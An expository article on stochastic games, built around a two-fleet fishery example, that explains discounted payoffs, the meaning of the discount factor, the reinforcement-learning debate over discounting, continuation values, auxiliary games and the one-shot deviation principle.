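# Discounted payoffs in stochastic games and the future effects of current actions

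## What a stochastic game is

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of players who interact over a series of stages. At each stage, their actions determine what each player earns now and affect the probabilities of the situations they could face next.

Two fishing fleets that share one stock are a natural example of a stochastic game. Every year each fleet decides how much to catch. A large catch earns more this year but leaves fewer fish to breed, so both fleets may find fewer fish next year, even if one of them held back. Levhari and Mirman (1980) built a well-known model of this conflict in *The Great Fish War*, where both catches change the fish population and each side takes account of what the other does. Other situations have the same structure. Radio transmitters share a channel, and packets that collide have to wait for a later time slot. A government sets a tax rate each period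 while its citizens decide how much to save. The state is what carries over from one stage to the next, which in these examples is the fish, the waiting packets and the savings.

The model combines two simpler ones: a game that several players play once, and a many-stage decision problem with only one player.

### Games that end after one move

A normal-form game consists of a finite list of players, a finite set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. All players choose at the same moment, collect their payoffs and stop. Suppose each fleet can either restrain its catch or take all it can, and suppose for now that there is only one season. The payoffs might be these, with the row fleet's first:

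| | Restrain | Take |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Take** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the same numbers as in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards).

A player can also choose at random by using a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities over the player's actions. Each player makes the random draw privately. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the row player restrains with probability 1/2 and the column player with probability 1/4. Both restrain with probability 1/8, only the row player restrains with probability 3/8, only the column player restrains with probability 1/8, and both take with probability 3/8. Weighting the payoffs in the table by these probabilities gives an average of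 1.375 for the row player and 2.625 for the column player.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of mixed strategy for every player such that no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In the table above, a fleet earns more by taking than by restraining, whatever the other fleet does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other takes. So the only equilibrium is for both to take, and each earns 1, though each would earn 3 if both restrained. Some games have several equilibria, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies.

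The fishing table is a general-sum game, meaning that the players' payoffs need not cancel. In a zero-sum game there are two players and one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single number per cell is enough. Matching pennies is the usual small example. Each player shows heads or tails, and the number in the cell is what the column player pays the row player:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
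| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |

No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium here, because whoever loses would rather have shown the other side. But a row player who shows each side with probability 1/2 expects 0 against anything the column player does. The column player can use the same mix to make sure that the row player expects no more than 0. That number, the payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to, is the value of the game. For a payoff matrix M, with x and y standing for the two players' mixed strategies, it is

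val(M) = max over x of min over y of Σ x(a) y(b) M(a,b),

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions a and b. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that taking the minimum and the maximum in the opposite order gives the same number, so it makes no difference which player commits to a mix first. The "zero" in zero-sum refers to the two payoffs adding up to nothing, and the value itself can be any number. Add 1 to every cell of matching pennies and the value becomes 1.

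### One player and many stages

A Markov decision process has stages but only one player. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells. The agent tries to step left or right, succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise stays put. It collects a reward of 1 on entering the right-hand cell and never leaves that cell again. The state is the cell the agent is in. Stepping from the left-hand cell to the middle one earns nothing, but it is the right move because it puts the agent one step from the reward. So even with one player, the immediate reward is a poor measure of what an action is worth.

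A Markov decision process has one player and treats everything else as an environment with fixed probabilities. It therefore cannot model a rival fleet as a second player that watches the stock and adjusts its catch.

### Putting the two together

A stochastic game has these parts:

- players, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states s;
- a set of actions for each player, with a = (a_1, …, a_n) standing for the joint action, that is, everybody's actions at one stage;
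- a stage payoff r_i(s,a), which is what player i earns when the players choose a in state s;
- a transition probability P(s'|s,a), which is the chance that the next state is s' after the players choose a in state s.

Each stage then runs as follows, in the standard account of Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*:

1. The players know the current state s.
2. Each of them chooses an action without seeing what the others are choosing.
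3. Everyone learns the joint action a, and player i receives r_i(s,a).
4. The game moves to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a), and the next stage begins there.

If we fix a state s and look only at its payoffs r_i(s,a), we get an ordinary normal-form game called the stage game at s, which leaves out everything that comes after. Stochastic games are difficult because the joint action a appears in both r_i and P. A player's current payoff and the probabilities of the next state both depend on what the other players do now, and in general no single player controls those probabilities.

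A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a repeated game. A single-state game that ends after one stage is a normal-form game.

The definition also covers some games that don't seem to fit it at first. Suppose a fleet's payoff depends on last year's catch as well as on this year's stock. If the modeller includes last year's catch in the state, the payoffs and the odds of moving to each next state again depend only on the current state and actions. A game of exactly ten stages fits too if the state includes the stage number and the game moves after the tenth stage to a state where every payoff is zero and which it never leaves. Both changes enlarge the set of states, sometimes greatly.

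The assumptions about information are harder to accept. In the basic model, everyone sees the state and everyone's past actions, but real fleets estimate the stock from surveys and don't always report their catch honestly. Sorin describes two lines of work that relax these assumptions. In one, players receive only signals about each other's actions. In the other, at least one player does not know the state, and the game then loses the recursive structure that allows analysis one stage at a time.

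The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in a paper also titled *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version was narrower than the definition above, because it required two players with opposed interests, finitely many states and actions, and play that ends with probability one. He proved that both players in such games have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped the requirement that play end. In the 1990s computer scientists adopted the model under the name "Markov game", most influentially Littman (1994) in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Both names are still used.

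### The fishery game

The two fleets can now have their future back. The fishery game has two players and two states, Good and Depleted, and it starts in Good. In either state each fleet restrains or takes. In Good the rules are:

| Joint action in Good | Payoff to fleet 1 | Payoff to fleet 2 | Probability that the next state is Depleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fleet 1 takes, fleet 2 restrains | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
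| Fleet 1 restrains, fleet 2 takes | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Both take | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the remaining probability the state stays Good. Depleted is an absorbing state, meaning that play can never leave it, and both fleets earn 0 there whatever they do. In the notation above, r_1(Good, (take, restrain)) = 5 and P(Depleted | Good, (take, restrain)) = 1/2.

The stage game at Good has the same payoffs as the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Only the last column is new. Each fleet that takes adds 1/2 to the probability of collapse, regardless of what the other fleet does. Taking also raises a fleet's immediate payoff, by 2 if the other fleet restrains (from 3 to 5) and by 1 if the other takes (from 0 to 1). Only the fleet that takes receives this gain, but a collapse ends the earnings of both.

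Two states are enough to show the tradeoff between a payoff now and a worse game later, and they keep the arithmetic short. They are a crude model of the biology, since real fish stocks shrink gradually and often recover. A serious model would track the quantity of fish, as Levhari and Mirman do.

### Strategies

A strategy in a one-shot game is a single choice of action, possibly a random one, whereas a strategy in a stochastic game is a rule for choosing actions throughout the game. These rules can differ in how much of the past they use.

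The history at stage t consists of every state up to and including the current one, and all past joint actions. A history-dependent strategy assigns a mixed action to every possible history, while a stationary strategy chooses a mixed action based only on the current state. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) also defines an intermediate type, the Markov strategy, which can depend only on the current state and the stage number.

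For a fleet in the fishery game, "while the stock is Good, take with probability 1/4" is a stationary strategy. "Restrain for five years, then take" is a Markov strategy, because it depends on the year. "Restrain until the other fleet takes, and from then on take every year" is history-dependent. A fleet following this last rule could face the same healthy stock in the same year and act differently depending on what its rival did three years earlier.

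A history-dependent strategy can take far more numbers to specify than a stationary one. In the fishery game, a stationary strategy is a single number, the probability of taking in Good, because nothing matters once the stock is Depleted. A history-dependent strategy needs a separate probability for every history that leaves the stock Good. There are 3^9 = 19,683 such histories for the tenth stage alone, because in each of the nine earlier stages the fleets could have chosen any of the three joint actions other than both taking.

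A player can randomise over a long game either by drawing one complete plan at the outset, with no further randomness, or by drawing a fresh action at every history. Sorin points out that the choice makes no difference here, because by a theorem of Harold Kuhn a player can produce the same distributions of play either way, as long as they remember what they knew and did. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the strategies it calls history-dependent, stationary and deterministic are usually called "behavioral", "positional" and "pure" in writing on stochastic games.

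Nash equilibrium applies to stochastic games with little change. Each player chooses a strategy for the whole game, and in equilibrium no player can do better by switching to another. If the strategies are stationary and no player can gain by deviating in any state, they form a stationary equilibrium, which economists usually call a Markov perfect equilibrium. Whether to let strategies depend on history is a substantive modelling choice. Levhari and Mirman had each side respond to the stock of fish and not to earlier behaviour. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied the same fishery but let the players respond to history as well.

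We still need to define "do better", because a strategy produces a stream of payoffs rather than a single number. Suppose fleet 2 restrains every year. If fleet 1 also restrains every year, it earns 3, 3, 3 and so on. If fleet 1 takes every year, it earns 5 in the first year, but the stock survives each year only with probability 1/2, so its expected payoffs are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. Taking earns more in the first year but less, on average, in every later year. To rank the two streams, fleet 1 has to decide how much a payoff next year counts relative to a payoff now, and the usual way to do that is with a discounted sum.

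## The discounted sum and what the discount factor means

The discounted sum multiplies a payoff t stages ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A payoff now has weight 1, a payoff at the next stage has weight γ, and one at the stage after that has weight γ². If s_t and a_t are the state and joint action t stages from now, player i's discounted payoff from state s is

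V_i(s) = E[ r_i(s_0,a_0) + γ r_i(s_1,a_1) + γ² r_i(s_2,a_2) + … ], with s_0 = s.

E is the average over the players' random choices and the random moves between states. V_i(s) depends on all the players' strategies, although the notation doesn't show them.

Fleet 1 can use this formula to compare restraining every year with taking every year, against a rival that always restrains. Restraining is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1−γ). Taking halves the expected payoff from one year to the next, so it is worth 5 + 5(γ/2) + 5(γ/2)² + … = 5/(1−γ/2). At γ = 0.5, taking is slightly better, at 6.67 against 6. At γ = 0.9, restraining is worth 30 and taking only 9.1. With everything else unchanged, the two strategies are equal at γ = 4/7, or about 0.57, and restraining is better at any higher γ.

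### How large the sum can get and how far ahead it reaches

The first H weights add up to (1−γ^H)/(1−γ). As H grows, γ^H shrinks to zero, so the full sum is 1/(1−γ). If no stage payoff is larger than r_max in absolute value, the discounted payoff can never exceed r_max/(1−γ), whatever the players do. Without discounting, two fleets that restrain forever and earn 3 a year would each have an infinite total, but so would two fleets that earn 2 a year, so we could not rank the two outcomes by their totals.

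Many authors multiply the whole sum by 1−γ, so that the weights add up to 1 and the result is a weighted average of the stage payoffs. In this normalised form, permanent restraint is worth 3 at every γ, whereas the plain sum is 30 at γ = 0.9 and 300 at γ = 0.99. Normalising makes it easier to compare different values of γ, and it is necessary when γ approaches 1, because the plain sum can then grow without limit. Under fixed stationary strategies, the normalised sum instead approaches the long-run average payoff per stage. For a fixed γ, the same strategies are best in both forms, because the two differ only by a positive constant factor.

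The normalised weights also measure how much a state matters. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the discounted fraction of time in a state as (1−γ) Σ γ^t p_t, where p_t is the probability of being in that state at stage t. When fleet 1 always takes and fleet 2 always restrains, this fraction is 0.18 for the Good state at γ = 0.9. Multiplying it by the payoff of 5 gives fleet 1's normalised payoff, about 0.91.

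The notation in this literature is easy to misread. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, weight stage m = 1, 2, 3, … by λ(1−λ)^(m−1) and call λ the discount rate. Their λ is 1−γ, so a small λ means patient players. Renault uses the same λ but calls it the discount factor.

The total weight 1/(1−γ) is also called the effective horizon. It is 10 stages at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. It is a rough scale, not a cut-off, since at γ = 0.99 the first 100 stages carry only 63% of the weight. The best effective horizon depends on the problem. In the simulated grid worlds of *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent collecting scattered items did best with effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps, while 128 was best in a four-room world with one large reward and several small ones.

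For an actual cut-off, suppose we ignore everything after the first H stages. If stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the ignored part is at most γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1−γ). Keeping the error within ε therefore requires

γ^H/(1−γ) ≤ ε, or H ≥ ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 this is ln(10,000)/ln(1/0.99) = 916.4, so H = 917 stages.

| γ | Effective horizon | Stages needed for an error of at most 0.01 |
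|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

An error tolerance of 0.01 is strict when the total can reach 100. If payoffs are normalised, the same tolerance only requires γ^H ≤ 0.01, which takes 459 stages at γ = 0.99. The bound holds for every combination of strategies, so a long enough finite game approximates the infinite one.

### What γ stands for

Economists usually read γ as impatience or interest. Renault relates it to an interest rate r, and in the notation used here, γ = 1/(1+r). At 5% interest, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952 today, because 0.952 in the bank would grow to 1 by then.

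Alternatively, γ can be the probability that there is a next stage. Suppose regulators close the fishery for good with probability 1−γ after each season, and the fleets add up what they earn until then. Attia and Oliu-Barton mention both interpretations. It is easy to prove that they agree for a risk-neutral player, who cares only about the expected total.

Suppose the game continues after each stage with the same probability γ, whatever the players do. Stage t is then reached with probability γ^t, and its payoff is zero if the game has already ended. The expected payoff from stage t is therefore γ^t E[r_i(s_t,a_t)], where the expectation is taken as if the game never stopped. Adding these terms over all stages gives the discounted sum, so a risk-neutral player ranks all strategies the same way whether γ represents interest or the chance of closure. When both are present, their factors multiply.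 With 5% interest and a 10% yearly chance of closure, γ = 0.952 × 0.9 ≈ 0.857.

The interest and stopping readings are not equivalent for a player who dislikes risk. At γ = 0.9, permanent restraint is a certain stream worth 30 under the interest reading, but under the stopping reading it is a gamble that averages 30, with a standard deviation of about 28 and a one in ten chance of ending after a single season with only 3.

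Random stopping also lets researchers run games of unlimited length in a laboratory. In *Strategic complexity and cognitive skills affect brain response in interactive decision-making*, subjects played a stochastic game of random length against computer programs.

Shapley's 1953 model had stopping probabilities and no discount factor. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) restate it. In every state and for every pair of actions, the game ends with positive probability, which may vary with the state and the actions. Let q be the smallest of these probabilities and M the largest stage payoff in absolute value. The chance of reaching stage t is at most (1−q)^t, so the expected total is at most M + (1−q)M + (1−q)²M + … = M/q. This is the earlier bound with q in place of 1−γ. A constant discount factor is the special case in which the game stops with probability 1−γ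 in every state and after every action.

Variable stopping lets the players influence how long the game is likely to last. In the fishery game, they do this through their effect on the stock, because earnings end for good once it is Depleted. If γ = 0.9 is the yearly chance that regulators keep the fishery open, the probability of another season with a healthy stock is 0.9 if both fleets restrain, 0.45 if one takes and 0 if both take. Without γ, the game would violate Shapley's condition because it could not end while both fleets restrained.

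Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that Shapley already saw how to treat constant and variable stopping similarly. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) extends this line of work by letting the discount factor depend on the state and letting both players choose when to stop. It proves that such games have a value and a Nash equilibrium.

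In reinforcement learning, γ is often used to keep the sum finite and make learning easier, rather than to represent interest or a chance of stopping. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents built on neural networks generally learn more stably with γ below 1, even when the task itself involves no discounting. But a γ chosen for convenience can still change which strategy is best, as 4/7 does for fleet 1.

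### Why the weights are exponential

Many sets of declining weights are possible, but powers of γ have the special property that a plan made in advance is still the preferred plan when the time comes. Suppose a fleet can sell a catch for 5 in some future year, or freeze it and sell it for 8 a year later. If the earlier date is t years away, the fleet compares 5γ^t with 8γ^(t+1). The factor γ^t cancels, so the fleet prefers to wait whenever γ is above 5/8, whether the earlier date is ten years away or today.

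Hyperbolic weights, such as 1/(1+t), lack this property. Five years before the early sale, that sale is worth 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and the late one 8/7 ≈ 1.14, so the fleet plans to wait. When the year of the early sale arrives, it is worth 5 and the late one 8/2 = 4, so the fleet sells early, even though it has learned nothing new.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). If weights depend only on how far away a payoff is, exponential weights are the only ones that always avoid reversals, because the tradeoff between two neighbouring stages must stay the same as both get closer. Each weight must then be the same multiple, γ, of the one before it, so if the first weight is 1, the weights are γ^t. Strotz considered two strategies for people who foresee their own reversals. They can bind themselves in advance, for instance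 with a contract, or choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

In a stochastic game, consistency means that a player who reaches a state values what follows exactly as they did when planning for it. This allows a single number per state to summarise the future. Without consistency, a player acts at different dates like several players with conflicting preferences.

Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008) used the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, where δ plays the role of γ and a β below 1 adds an extra preference for the present. They could still compute the possible future payoffs recursively and characterise the equilibria. Their weights have a finite sum, whereas the hyperbolic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so hyperbolic weights don't give a finite value even to a constant payoff.

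A player can have weights that look hyperbolic and still be consistent. Suppose the fleet doesn't know the yearly chance that the fishery stays open, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that the fishery is still open after t years is then 1/(1+t), the same weights as before. If the fishery has stayed open for five years, the fleet has evidence that closure is unlikely, and its estimate of the chance of one more year is 6/7. Waiting is worth 8 × 6/7 ≈ 6.9, more than 5, so the fleet keeps to its plan. When weights come from the risk of stopping, whether a player keeps to a plan depends on what the player learns along the way.

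### Players with different discount factors

Two fleets that borrow at different interest rates have different discount factors γ_i. In the fishery game, if its rival restrains, a fleet with γ_1 = 0.5 prefers to take every year, while one with γ_2 = 0.9 prefers to restrain.

Unequal discount factors also break the zero-sum property. Suppose player 1 wins 1 from player 2 now and loses 1 to player 2 at the next stage. The payoffs sum to zero at each stage, but player 1's discounted total is 1−γ_1 and player 2's is −1+γ_2, which add to γ_2−γ_1. Results about zero-sum stochastic games with discounting therefore rely on a common discount factor.

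In general-sum games, players with different discount factors can both gain by trading payoffs across time. Suppose two fleets share a fishing ground that only one can use each year, and the one that uses it earns 1. Again let γ_1 = 0.5 and γ_2 = 0.9. If they toss a coin every year, each has a normalised payoff of 0.5. If instead fleet 1 has the ground for the first two years and fleet 2 has it forever after, both do better, with fleet 1 getting 1−0.5² = 0.75 and fleet 2 getting 0.9² = 0.81. This would be impossible with equal discount factors, because the two normalised payoffs would always add up to 1.

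Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, developed the general theory of two-player repeated games with discounting. When the players discount equally, no plan can give them more than an average of stage-game outcomes, and sufficiently patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what they could secure alone. When the players discount unequally, the set of feasible payoffs is typically larger, but Lehrer and Pauzner show that many of the trades that enlarge it are not sustainable, however patient the players are. In the example, fleet 1 earns nothing from the third year on, so it would break the agreement then if it could secure anything at all by contesting the ground. Fujishige and Chen (2013) found that a longer horizon generally enlarges the set of feasible payoffs further, because the players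 have more dates to trade across.

People do find such trades. In the repeated coordination games of *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, the impatient player typically got the higher payoff for the first two or three rounds, and the patient player got it after that.

### Is a discounted sum the right goal for an agent that never stops?

Some tasks have no natural end, such as routing internet packets or cooling a data centre. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argued that maximizing a discounted sum is the wrong goal for a single agent in such tasks. By the usual definition, a policy (the reinforcement learning term for a strategy) is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. But policy A may be better in one state and policy B in another, in which case the definition doesn't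 rank them. This is harmless in a small problem where the agent can represent every policy, because one of them is always best in all states. A neural network with limited capacity may be unable to represent that policy, and there may be no best policy among those it can represent.

The obvious fix is to average the discounted values over states, which gives each policy a single score. Naik and colleagues considered weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. If the agent's starting state is drawn from this distribution, its state has the same distribution at every later stage, so its expected payoff at each stage is the policy's long-run average, r̄. The policy's score is then r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1−γ). Since 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, γ does not affect the ranking, and the agent is maximising the average payoff.

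One could instead score a policy from the state where the agent starts. Naik and colleagues object that an agent that runs forever may never return to its starting state, so that state should get no special weight. This is convincing for a data centre, but much less so for a fleet that pays interest on its loans, because early earnings are worth more to it. The long-run average is also unaffected by anything temporary. In the fishery game, a fleet that takes with probability 0.01 a year and one that takes every year both end up with a depleted stock and a long-run average of zero, although the first can expect many more good years.

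Others suggest keeping the discounted sum and setting γ close to 1. Naik and colleagues answer that how close it must be depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which a learning agent doesn't know in advance, and that many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. They illustrate the first problem with a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the start and the reward of 2 comes on the fifth step, the agent chooses the larger reward only if γ⁴ is above 1/2, or γ is above about 0.84. In a similar example in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the threshold is about 0.80.

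The dispute has continued, and recent work mostly shows the effects of discounting when the discount factor corresponds to nothing in the task. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, describe a robot on a line of positions 0 to 5 that should reach position 5. A move from position x costs x+1, so going straight from 0 to the goal costs 1+2+3+4+5 = 15. The robot can also push against the wall at 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total cost of pushing is infinite. At γ = 0.9 it is 10, while reaching the goal costs 11.4, so pushing against the wall forever is optimal. Going to the goal is optimal only if γ is above about 0.916.

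*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that a reward for success at the end of a task favours early success if the task can finish early. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 50% chance of succeeding at step 10 is worth 0.45, while a 90% chance of succeeding at step 100 is worth 0.33. This bias disappears if every attempt has the same fixed length.

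*ProCredit* (2026) reports the effect in AI agents that work through tasks in many turns. At γ = 0.95, every extra turn that leaves the task unchanged delays all later rewards and so reduces their value by 5%. Agents trained with that discount factor used fewer turns. Their success on easy tasks hardly changed, but it fell on medium and hard ones, which need more turns. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) raises a related concern about agents that must keep adapting for a very long time. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so it hardly affects what the agent does now. The average-reward objective does not give rewards less weight for arriving later.

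Practitioners have not settled on whether to discount. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats γ as part of the objective and makes discounting optional for finite tasks. Treating γ this way is reasonable if the designer prefers earlier results or if γ represents a real chance of stopping. The results of Georgiev and colleagues and of *ProCredit* are evidence against discounting when γ is used only for convenience.

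Using an average instead of the discounted sum still requires tuning. Georgiev and colleagues also analyse a robot that returns to the start each time it reaches the goal and minimises its average cost per step. If we apply this measure to the line of positions, with one extra step for the return, a round trip costs 15 over six steps, or 2.5 per step, while pushing against the wall still costs only 1 per step. The robot makes the trip only if the designer adds a bonus of more than 9 for reaching the goal.

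## How an action's future effects enter its value

Every payoff in the discounted sum except the first carries at least one factor of γ. Taking that factor out splits the sum into the current payoff and everything that comes after it:

V_i(s) = E[ r_i(s_0,a_0) + γ ( r_i(s_1,a_1) + γ r_i(s_2,a_2) + … ) ], with s_0 = s.

The inner brackets contain another discounted sum, which starts one stage later in state s_1. If all players use stationary strategies, they play from s_1 onward as they would if the game had started there. Therefore, the expected value of the inner sum given s_1 is V_i(s_1).

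Now fix the joint action a at the first stage. Player i earns r_i(s,a), and the next state is s' with probability P(s'|s,a). So the value of a to player i is

Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_i(s'),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Q_i(s,a) is what player i can expect if the players choose a now and follow their strategies from the next stage on. The sum Σ P(s'|s,a) V_i(s') is the continuation value. Averaging Q_i(s,a) over the joint actions that the strategies produce in state s gives V_i(s) again.

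Fink's *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (1964) gives this equation for any number of players, each with their own discount factor. Fink describes a player's strategy as reflecting "a concern both for the game now being played" and for the situation likely to come next.

The formula extends only one stage ahead, but V_i(s') already includes everything that could follow s'. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* has a one-player example. In the first state, the player can earn 5 and stay, or earn 10 and move to a second state. The second state also gives 10, then leads to a third state with probability 0.9 and back to the first with probability 0.1. The third state gives −100 at every stage from then on. At γ = 0.3, staying in the first state forever is worth 5/0.7 ≈ 7.1. The third state is worth −100/0.7 ≈ −143, which makes the second state worth about −28 despite its payoff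 of 10. The player should stay, because moving to the second state once is worth only 10 − 0.3 × 28 ≈ 1.5.

V_i appears on both sides of these equations, but they can still be solved. When the strategies are fixed, there is one linear equation per state, and Fink proved that discounting gives the system exactly one solution. Suppose each fleet in the fishery game takes with probability 1/4 while the stock is Good. Each fleet then earns 2.6875 a year on average, and the stock survives each year with probability 0.75, so V = 2.6875 + 0.75γV. At γ = 0.8, a Good stock is worth 6.7 to each fleet. It would be worth 15 if both fleets always restrained.

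History-dependent strategies need more than one number per state, because the value of reaching s' can then depend on how the players got there.

### The auxiliary game

At each state s, the values Q_i(s,a) for all joint actions a form the payoffs of a one-shot game called the auxiliary game. It has the same players and actions as the stage game, but its payoffs also include discounted future payoffs. In *Discounted Stochastic Games*, Sorin defines the auxiliary game for any assumed continuation values, even ones that no strategies produce.

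In the fishery game, let v be the value to each fleet of finding the stock Good next year. A depleted stock is worth 0. The auxiliary game at Good is then:

| | Restrain | Take |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 + γv, 3 + γv | γv/2, 5 + γv/2 |
| **Take** | 5 + γv/2, γv/2 | 1, 1 |

Taking lowers a fleet's future payoffs by γv/2, whatever the other fleet does. It raises the fleet's current payoff by 2 if the other fleet restrains and by 1 if the other fleet takes. So if γv is above 4, restraining is better against either action, and if γv is below 2, taking is better against either action. If γv is between 2 and 4, a fleet does best to take if the other fleet restrains and to restrain if the other fleet takes.

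The value of v depends on how the fleets will behave, so we can't choose it freely. In a stationary equilibrium, the players' mixed actions must be an equilibrium of the auxiliary game in every state, and the continuation values in those games must be the ones that the strategies produce. Sorin proved that strategies meeting both conditions are an equilibrium of the whole stochastic game. This is not obvious, because the auxiliary game only covers changes to a single action, while a player in the real game could change a whole plan.

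### A best reply solves a Markov decision process

Suppose fleet 2 takes with probability 1/4 whenever the stock is Good, and fleet 1 knows this. Fleet 1 can then treat its rival's choice as random. If fleet 1 restrains, it earns 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 on average and the stock stays Good with probability 7/8. If it takes, it earns 5 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 4 on average and the stock stays Good with probability 3/8. These payoffs and probabilities define a Markov decision process with fleet 1 as the only player. At γ = 0.8, always restraining is worth 2.25/(1 − 0.8 × 7/8) = 7.5, and always taking is worth 4/(1 − 0.8 × 3/8) ≈ 5.7.

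Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, gives the general construction. Let π_−i(a_−i|s) be the probability that the other players choose the actions a_−i in state s. Player i then faces the rewards and transition probabilities

r̃_i(s,a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i|s) r_i(s,a) and P̃(s'|s,a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i|s) P(s'|s,a),

where both sums run over the other players' actions. A best reply is an optimal strategy for this decision process.

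David Blackwell proved in 1965 that every discounted Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal strategy that is stationary and deterministic. *Markov Decision Problems* gives the intuition. Suppose an optimal strategy behaves differently after two histories that end in the same state. The player faces the same possibilities after both histories, so can use whichever behaviour earns more in both cases without losing anything. Repeating this for all histories produces a stationary strategy.

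A player whose rivals all use stationary strategies gains nothing from remembering the past, so a stationary equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players may use history-dependent strategies.

If fleet 2 restrains only until fleet 1 first takes, fleet 1 can no longer predict its rival's action from the condition of the stock alone. Fleet 1 still faces a Markov decision process, but the state must now include whether fleet 1 has ever taken.

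### Why checking one-stage deviations is enough

In a game with 20 states and two actions in each, a player has 2^20, or about a million, strategies even if we count only stationary ones without randomness. The one-shot deviation principle makes it unnecessary to test a strategy against every alternative. A one-shot deviation changes the action at a single point and leaves the rest of the strategy the same. If no one-shot deviation raises a player's payoff from any state, no other change of strategy does either, so 20 comparisons are enough.

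In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces the result to Blackwell and proves it by contradiction. For a fleet with γ = 0.8, the argument starts by assuming that no one-shot deviation from the fleet's strategy increases its total payoff, but some other plan increases it by 1.

1. Let the fleet follow the other plan for 18 years and then return to its original strategy. Yearly payoffs lie between 0 and 5, so what happens after year 18 can change the total by at most 5 × 0.8^18/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45. The shortened plan therefore still earns at least 0.55 more than the original strategy.
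2. Consider the eighteenth year. From then on, the shortened plan differs from the original strategy in that year only, so it is a one-shot deviation. Such deviations don't pay, so the fleet can return to its original strategy a year earlier without losing anything.
3. The same reasoning applies to the seventeenth year, then the sixteenth, and so on back to the first. At the end no deviation is left, but the fleet should still be earning at least 0.55 more than its original strategy earns. This is impossible.

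Discounting makes the first step possible because it limits how much the distant future can matter. Without that limit, the principle can fail. Suppose a fleet cares only about a prize of 1, which a conservation fund pays if the fleet restrains every year forever. A fleet that always takes would gain nothing by restraining for one year, or for any finite number of years, but it would gain the prize by always restraining.

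Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, used a more direct argument, with a probability of stopping instead of a discount factor. Suppose again that no one-shot deviation pays. Then whatever plan player i follows, the expected payoff at stage t satisfies

E[r_i(s_t,a_t)] ≤ E[V_i(s_t)] − γ E[V_i(s_{t+1})].

Multiplying this by γ^t and summing over all stages makes the left side the plan's discounted payoff. On the right, every term cancels except V_i(s_0), since each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So no plan's payoff exceeds V_i(s_0), the payoff from the original strategy.

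The same sum bounds the possible gain from deviating when a strategy is only nearly optimal. If no one-shot deviation gains more than ε, no plan gains more than ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). Small errors in single actions can therefore add up to a large loss when γ is close to 1. Sorin gives the corresponding bound for zero-sum games.

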